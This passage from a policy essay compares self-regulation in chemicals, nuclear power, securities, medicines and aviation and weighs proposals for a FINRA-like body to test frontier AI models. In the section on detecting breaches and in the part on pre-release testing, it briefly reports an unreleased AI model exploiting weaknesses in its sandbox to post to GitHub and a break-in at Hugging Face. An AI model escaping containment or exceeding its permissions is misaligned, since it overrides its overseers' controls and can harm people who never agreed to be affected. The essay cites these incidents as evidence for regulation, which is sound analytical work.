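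King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

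The register records emissions in pounds, but a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox therefore divided the emissions of each chemical by the smallest spill that requires an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emits 100 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 100 + 10 = 110. They then estimated the usual score each year for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. If the usual score was 90, this plant did 20 points worse than its peers. They averaged these differences across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

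Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, so companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from joining. Members also improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members cut their emissions faster while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, companies could use membership to look as careful as the best members without doing the work.

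The evidence that joining made companies worse is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although the test could detect little because few companies joined or left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. The study does support the conclusion that the programme gave its members no visible advantage in reducing toxic emissions.

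Later research suggests that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

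Both findings could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, may kill its employees and makes the news, whereas few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. Companies may therefore have taken the safety codes more seriously.

The association strengthened the programme after 2000. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman Terry Yosie answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a modernised management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 members had to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary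 self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

These studies cannot rule out a small effect, but their results are disappointing compared with those from Gujarat, where better audits reduced pollution. Gujarat's auditors measured emissions and had the backing of a public regulator, whereas Responsible Care's certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system. Similarly, an AI company could pass an audit of its safety procedures and still train a dangerous model.

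### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year on the recommendation of a presidential panel (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain why nuclear operators accepted policing by their own industry. Each had invested heavily in plants that could run only with the government's permission. Another serious accident might have turned the public against nuclear power and closed even plants with excellent records, so the best operators had a strong interest in how the worst behaved.

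The operators also share the cost of accidents. Oil and Gas Investor's *Oil spill liability solution* reports that under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant was responsible for the first $300 million of damage to others, and the whole industry for more than $10 billion beyond that. With 104 reactors then running, a disaster at one could have cost operators roughly $100 million for each of the other reactors.

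About every two years, a team from INPO and other power companies reviews each plant and delivers its criticism to the owner's chief executive in person. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010. INPO also gives each plant a numerical rating, which the industry's joint insurance company considers when it sets the plant's premium. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed problems. Its board members are all nuclear executives, but INPO does not lobby for the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association both policed its members and lobbied for them, and its original purpose was to protect them from harmful regulation.

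The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of it as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked much better once the NRC had acted. INPO had pressed the owner for years to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing report, and the chairman and president soon left.

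INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told a presidential commission in 2010 that American reactors' output had risen from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to 91%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's "Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency" (2012) linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance, as private owners earned more by keeping plants running.

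Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC can miss a serious danger. Neither organisation caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential so that employees will speak frankly. The public therefore has to trust that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns enough from INPO and from its own inspectors. That arrangement may be reasonable for nuclear power, because the NRC has inspectors at every plant, but it would be a poor one for AI, because no American agency has inspectors inside AI companies.

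### Securities: private enforcement under a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund it, and federal securities law gives it its powers. FINRA drafts rules and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comment and can reject them. FINRA's examiners inspect brokerage firms and their records. A firm that breaks the rules can face a fine, a suspension or expulsion. It can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

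Congress has generally required brokerage firms to belong to a self-regulatory body since 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Expulsion is therefore a severe penalty. A firm without a membership ordinarily cannot deal with the public, whereas a chemical company expelled from its trade association could have kept making chemicals.

Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than complying. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about 3% of Robinhood's revenue that year.

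FINRA can also be slow to use its powers. In the first year after it gained the authority to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it based the count on public records of complaints and disciplinary action.

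In 2009 an internal review found that FINRA had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. FINRA failed to pursue them, partly because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction. A government agency would not necessarily have done better, because the SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and did not stop him until 2009.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote this judgment and also cite the former Treasury official Graham Steele, who thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider regulatory system. FINRA is thus a somewhat discouraging model, because it has trouble disciplining the firms that pay for it even though it has the legal powers that Responsible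 Care lacked.

### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

The three cases suggest that self-regulation works better when companies suffer from one another's failures, when someone competent can see a breach, when a breach leads to a real penalty, and when a public authority can step in.

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Reputation | Reputation, permission to operate, accident costs | Limited, since customers can change brokers | Reputation and the threat of new laws |
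| Who can see a breach | The company; the public, for toxic emissions | Other operators and the NRC | FINRA and the SEC | Mainly the company and evaluators it admits |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, higher premiums | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | None from an industry body |
| Public authority | Enforces environmental law but not the code | Can close a plant | Approves rules and reviews penalties | Some state and EU powers; no federal law written for frontier safety |

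Formal powers and members' need for each other to behave well can each partly make up for a lack of the other. INPO has few formal powers, but its members badly need each other to be careful. Brokers have much less need for their competitors to behave well, and may even gain customers when one is caught cheating. FINRA depends more heavily on compulsory membership and penalties.

A catastrophe caused by one AI company's model could bring strict laws for all developers, but smaller accidents may not frighten any developer's customers. Anthropic earned just over half of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 in the third quarter, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This does not show what customers would do after a fatal accident, but it suggests that AI developers do not yet depend on each other's safety in the way nuclear operators did.

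Frontier AI developers also compete much harder than nuclear operators did. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor safely. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists three obstacles to copying INPO in the oil industry: worries about trade secrets, the number of companies and the variety of their technology. Frontier developers should be easier to organise than nuclear operators, because there are fewer of them than the 26 American utilities that owned reactors in 2010. But trade secrets are at least as serious a problem for them as for oil companies, since Anthropic hides its models' architecture even from METR. An American body would also have little influence over Chinese developers, whose accidents could damage the whole industry.

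Congress could give the companies a stronger stake in one another's safety by making them share the cost of a very large accident. If five developers split $10 billion in damages equally, a disaster at one would cost each of the others $2 billion, so they would have good reason to insist on inspecting one another. But the careless company would pay only a fifth of the damage, so its premiums would have to rise after a bad inspection, as a nuclear operator's can. The members would also have a motive to shut out newcomers they considered risky, and could use risk as a pretext for shutting out others.

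Breaches are hard for outsiders to detect in AI. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to post a result on the website GitHub. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders could not have known about it otherwise. State laws that require incident reports will help if someone checks for incidents the companies leave out.

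The AI companies have no industry body that can punish them, and competition law would restrict one that tried. A company expelled from a voluntary association could still sell its models, and the White House Accord carries no legal penalties.

The federal government can act against a developer, as it did with export controls in June, but it lacks a stable agency to back an industry body. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own evaluator, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Avoiding that conflict of interest is understandable, but it leaves fewer qualified candidates.

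### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. A Lawfare contributor had already suggested the idea in April, and Google had included a version in its June plan for federal regulation. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other AI companies, and he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. The idea was still only under discussion when Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote on 2 December.

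The leading AI companies would pay for the body Demis Hassabis has proposed, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, working with government laboratories on national security. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

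Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI business and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark calling it "excellent". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety nonprofit, saw the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

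Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The SEC would oversee the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear which tests the administration wanted or who would pay for them.

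Bengio's point about the timetable is probably the most important. In its voluntary stage, the body would have better tests than Responsible Care but no more power over its members, and a company could withhold the model that most needed testing. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but a company that disliked them could keep arguing that they were not yet effective. FINRA's predecessor began work in 1939, 44 years before Congress generally required brokerages to join such a body. For the last two decades of that period, the SEC directly supervised brokers who stayed out, but AI companies that declined to volunteer would face no equivalent federal regulator.

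Industry funding might also cause more trouble than it does at FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can offend almost any of them without much risk. If five AI companies paid equal shares, the new body would lose a fifth of its budget if one left. Compulsory fees would solve this. Industry money would, however, let the body pay for computing and offer salaries closer to those at the companies it inspects, which a government agency would struggle to do.

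An AI industry body's power to coordinate a slowdown needs particular care. Members of the New York Stock Exchange used to fix the commissions they charged, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply because the SEC supervised the rates. The SEC had already abolished the fixed rates by then, but only after supervising them for decades. Government supervision of an AI body could similarly let companies legally coordinate a slowdown, whether it was necessary or just profitable for them.

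Hassabis's plan also leaves gaps that FINRA's structure would not close. Testing before release would still miss accidents that happen while a company uses a model internally. Kahn adds that a rule for models sold in the United States would cover foreign companies that sell there, but not a model another country built for its military.

### Whether it would be a licensing agency

Kahn reports that in July David Sacks said Hassabis's idea of a FINRA for AI had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Sacks has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, so he might have been expected to object that such a body would be a government licensing agency under another name.

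The objection is largely right about the compulsory stage, but wrong about the voluntary stage, when a company could release a model without the body's approval. If nobody may sell a frontier model in the United States until it passes a test, the organisation that runs the test decides who gets a licence, whether or not it belongs to the government. FINRA licenses individual brokers in much the same way. But this power would also make the body more effective than Responsible Care, so anyone who wants the body to have real penalties has to accept something like a licence.

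Another problem with a private licensing body is that its board may include the applicants' competitors. The Washington Examiner article proposes letting such a body test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but leaving the final decision about a release to a federal supervisor. A federal appeals court imposed a similar limit on FINRA in 2024, when it blocked FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that the Constitution probably does not allow a private body to put a firm out of business without government review.

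With that change, Hassabis's plan would come closer to Amodei's, which from the start gives a federal agency the power to block a model. The industry body would supply the testers and the money, and the government would decide. The SEC knows securities fraud well but has no comparable experience with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so as supervisor it would have to hire specialists or borrow them from other agencies. Otherwise it would have little basis for overruling a body that the AI companies paid for.

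## Regulators that work to the industry's timetable: medicines and aircraft

If the tests Demis Hassabis proposes became compulsory, no company could sell a frontier model in the United States without passing them. Drug companies and aircraft makers have worked under similar rules for decades. They lose sales every day they wait for approval, so they press their regulators to decide quickly. The regulators have come to rely on the companies for money or engineers.

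### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. By the late 1980s the agency had too few reviewers, and AIDS patients were protesting that people were dying while they waited for treatments. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies now pay a fee with each new drug application, recently more than $4 million if it includes clinical data, and the FDA spends the money on reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA promises to decide on most applications by a target date.

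Congress shortened the FDA's review target for ordinary drugs to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to meet these targets for 90% of applications, but no law requires it to, and it can meet a target by rejecting a drug.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The money for extra reviewers probably mattered more than its source. In a 2003 study, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues attributed faster approvals mainly to a larger staff, whoever paid for it.

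A company pays the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the fee does not buy a favourable decision. Drug companies have influence as a group, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with them before each renewal. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs. The agency would lose many of its reviewers if the law lapsed, which gives its officials a strong reason to accept targets that the industry likes. For the first ten years, the law also kept the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The companies were paying for faster reviews, but faster approvals made that monitoring more important for patients.

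### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines made approvals less safe. They collected the approval times of every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the 1992 law, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

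The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds that a drug later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise because such problems are rare. For withdrawals, the data were consistent with an odds ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005.

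| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the corrected data | 88 | 226 |
| Withdrawn or given a black-box warning, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Withdrawn or given a black-box warning, corrected data | 15% | 5% |

After the correction, drugs approved near a deadline were still three times as likely as other drugs to have serious problems, down from almost five times. The percentages correspond to about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the others. If the 88 had done as well as the rest, only about four would have had serious problems, so the deadlines may account for roughly nine troubled drugs over 13 years. With so few cases, a handful of errors could change the result considerably, though a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 50.

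The deadlines may not have caused all of the extra safety problems. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. But the most difficult drugs should miss the deadline, and those were in the comparison group. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of discussion. The deadlines probably led the FDA to approve some drugs it would otherwise have examined longer.

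### What waiting costs patients

People also die waiting for effective drugs to be approved. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. They did not count harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, but the gap is wide enough that the law probably did more good than harm, even if Carpenter is right about the deadlines.

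The best review time depends on the drug. Suppose a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year, so that two more months of review would lead to 200 deaths. Suppose the extra review would also cut the chance of missing a deadly side effect from 15% to 5%, and that such a side effect would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting would then prevent 100 deaths on average but cause 200, so the FDA should approve the drug now. If patients already have an equally good treatment, waiting would cause almost no deaths and still prevent 100 on average.

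The company, however, loses two months of sales either way, so its interest in speed matches the patients' interest for the first drug and conflicts with it for the second. The FDA's shorter target for priority drugs therefore makes sense, but there is much less reason to hold the agency to a strict date for a drug that offers little new.

Officials have their own reasons to be slow, because the public can identify patients harmed by a bad drug but rarely those who died because a good drug came late. A cautious regulator therefore gets less blame than a hasty one. Some outside pressure for speed helps correct this, but drug companies need not be the ones who negotiate the timetable, since patients and doctors also want effective drugs quickly.

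### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. It has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to do part of this work, and federal law lets it delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private people. Since 2009, the FAA has allowed Boeing to select and manage a group of employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. Before then, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and they reported directly to it.

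This arrangement creates a clear conflict of interest. An engineer in the group must give the FAA an honest judgment of an aircraft, while Boeing pays her salary and decides her promotion. But the case for delegation is strong. Manufacturers employ many of the people who best understand a new aircraft, and most aviation authorities delegate some of their work. The system had also coincided with an excellent safety record. In more than ten years before the 737 MAX crashes, American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned this review from its own specialists and others at NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

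The FAA office responsible for Boeing certified the parts of each design that the FAA had not delegated, and it supervised the Boeing employees who certified the rest. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX by November 2016.

### How Boeing got the 737 MAX approved

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which promised airlines up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees a month later that he saw little business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing gave up its plan for a new aircraft and put new engines on the 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*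 (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an analyst's estimate that the new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Boeing's 737 MAX was easier to approve because the FAA treated it as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. The FAA therefore had to examine only the parts Boeing had changed and those the changes affected. The international reviewers concluded that the FAA had followed this rule properly, but that the rule did not adequately address how multiple changes could interact. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for alerting the crew to faults would be too expensive.

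Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money.

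The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the air, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

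The House committee's staff pieced together what Boeing employees knew about the system and what they told the FAA. The "representatives" in the table are the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic"; four representatives learned of this | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a response within four seconds |
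| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training; a representative agreed | The committee had no evidence that the representative passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agreed to the removal without knowing about the redesign |
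| June 2016 | A representative worried about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation; test pilots dismissed the concerns | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes; a representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020 | The representative did not tell the FAA |

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had installed a faulty replacement sensor the day before. It set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it. The previous crew had survived the same malfunction, but their captain did not record how they had stopped it. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failure set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.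 Governments around the world then grounded the MAX.

### Whether delegation was to blame

The House report, written by Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture" as well as Boeing's mistakes. The international reviewers were less critical, and thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it well. In this case, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it properly. The FAA office that dealt with Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and some of its staff knew little about important parts of the design.

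The evidence fits the reviewers' account somewhat better. Some of the FAA's failures had nothing to do with delegation. For example, FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. More government engineers would not have prevented that, because the FAA's own engineers had already objected.

Boeing employees who acted for the FAA raised concerns about MCAS that did not reach the regulator. In 2015 one of them asked whether a single failed sensor could set off the system, and in 2016 one raised the combination of problems that later brought down both planes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

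No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result with the FAA, and the House staff accepted that the representatives broke no regulation in some of the cases where they stayed silent. An honest employee could therefore follow every rule and still leave the FAA unaware of a crucial fact about the aircraft.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the plane without a pilot's command, and penalizes them if they don't. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assign its own staff to advise them. Manufacturers may not stop these employees from talking to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how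 pilots will respond before it delegates decisions about a critical new system.

The law has not removed the commercial pressure. It barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress granted the exemption Boeing had asked for in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots who fly several versions benefit from similar cockpits.

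In February 2024, an expert panel required by law found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the employees who acted for the FAA, but could still retaliate against those employees through pay and layoff decisions. A direct line to the regulator helps employees send warnings, but it does not protect their pay or jobs.

### Staff, fees and direct lines in AI

Hiring more public experts is the easiest of these remedies to apply to AI. Carpenter's work suggests that a regulator with enough staff can be faster without lowering its standards. A regulator with too few experts may not fully understand what it is approving, as happened with the FAA and MCAS. AI companies that want quick decisions have a good reason to support an agency with a large, well-paid staff. But experts help only if managers listen to them, so an AI agency's technical staff should also be able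 to put their objections on the public record when a manager overrules them.

Fees on AI companies could pay for that staff, but companies should not negotiate the agency's deadlines in exchange. Congress could set a compulsory fee without an expiry date and let the agency publish its own targets after hearing from companies, customers and outside researchers. AI companies would then lack much of the leverage that drug companies have at each fee renewal. The agency might become slow if it faced no pressure, so Congress should make it report how long its reviews take and why.

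Deadlines could do more damage in AI than in medicine. A standard drug review has a target of 10 months, whereas Hassabis would have companies submit a model at least 30 days before release. That minimum is shorter than the two-month window in which Carpenter found more problems, so an AI agency might make nearly all its decisions in a hurry. It could reduce the risk by pausing the deadline when a company changes the model or when reviewers find something they don't understand. It should also publish the date of each decision and any serious problem that emerges later. Carpenter could test the FDA's decisions only because its approval dates and safety warnings were public.

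Direct reporting lines would suit AI companies' internal safety teams. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic danger, but that protection may come too late or be too narrow. When a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety problem, a colleague said he didn't think so. Few people at that point would have thought they had a catastrophe to report. A better rule would let designated safety staff discuss ordinary technical doubts with an agency without asking their employer. OpenAI's limits on Apollo Research's conversations with employees do roughly the opposite.

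These lines would be of little use if nobody receiving the warnings understood them. AI companies could also respond by writing less down or by keeping safety staff away from sensitive projects. The law would therefore have to require companies to disclose important test results, as the 2020 aviation law does for critical systems.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs because all are useful but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. That is a sensible reason to want testing, but US rules for drugs and aircraft differ from those for frontier AI in ways that affect which lessons apply to AI.

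| | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | From the FDA | From the FAA | No general requirement |
| Permission for risky tests before sale | The FDA can stop a human trial | The FAA certifies experimental aircraft for test flights | No general requirement |
| Important changes after approval | Usually need approval | Need approval | The developer decides |
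| Removing a dangerous product | Recall remaining stock | Ground the fleet | Switch off a hosted model; nobody can recall open weights |

If Congress required approval before sale, AI companies would probably press for firm deadlines, narrow tests and permission to certify their own work. Legislators should expect these requests even from a company that sincerely wanted the law.

Models also change more often than aircraft do. A developer can give a released model new tools, alter its instructions or weaken a safeguard, and each change may look minor. MCAS shows the danger, because the FAA first learned of a mild version that Boeing later made much more powerful. An AI regulator would need to re-examine a model when a change significantly affects what it can do, even if its name stays the same. But testing every small update would waste reviewers' time and could delay fixes.

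A developer can often correct a hosted model within hours, whereas the FAA kept the MAX out of American service for about 20 months while Boeing redesigned its software and the agency reviewed it. That speed favours lighter checks before release combined with close monitoring afterwards, but only for dangers that people can notice and reverse in time. This approach does not work for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or for open weights.

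AI models can also do harm in tests before any sale, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. For dangerous internal tests, the rules for drug trials are a fairly close precedent and a better model than the rules for selling drugs. An American company that wants to try an experimental drug on people must first send the FDA its plan and generally wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. Participants must also consent. A model that escapes from a test can harm people who never agreed to take part, so the argument for requiring prior permission may be stronger for AI.

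Amodei's November proposal also covers training and internal use, so it fits this danger better than the aviation-style regulation he asked for in June. His June essay left open whether a government agency "similar to the FAA" or authorised private organisations should do the testing. The 737 MAX makes that choice look less clear-cut, because the FAA had left much of its testing to the manufacturer. A law that copied the FAA would have to specify how much the agency could delegate and to whom.

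In the same essay, Amodei asks for stricter rules for AI and faster regulatory review of drugs developed with its help. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to produce better candidates, and more of them than the present system can handle. He wants regulators to prepare standards for replacing some animal tests and parts of clinical trials with AI simulations once the simulations work. For such uses of AI, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about them missing risks.

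These positions are compatible, because a regulator can be both too lax about a new danger and too slow to approve a good medicine. Philipson's estimates support his concern about delay. But most of those seven to eight years go on clinical trials, not on the FDA's final review, so shortening that time means accepting different evidence as well as hiring more staff. Anthropic also sells AI to researchers and would benefit if regulators accepted AI results in place of slower experiments. The FDA would need its own experts to decide when a simulation was good enough, or it would have to ask the companies that sell simulations.
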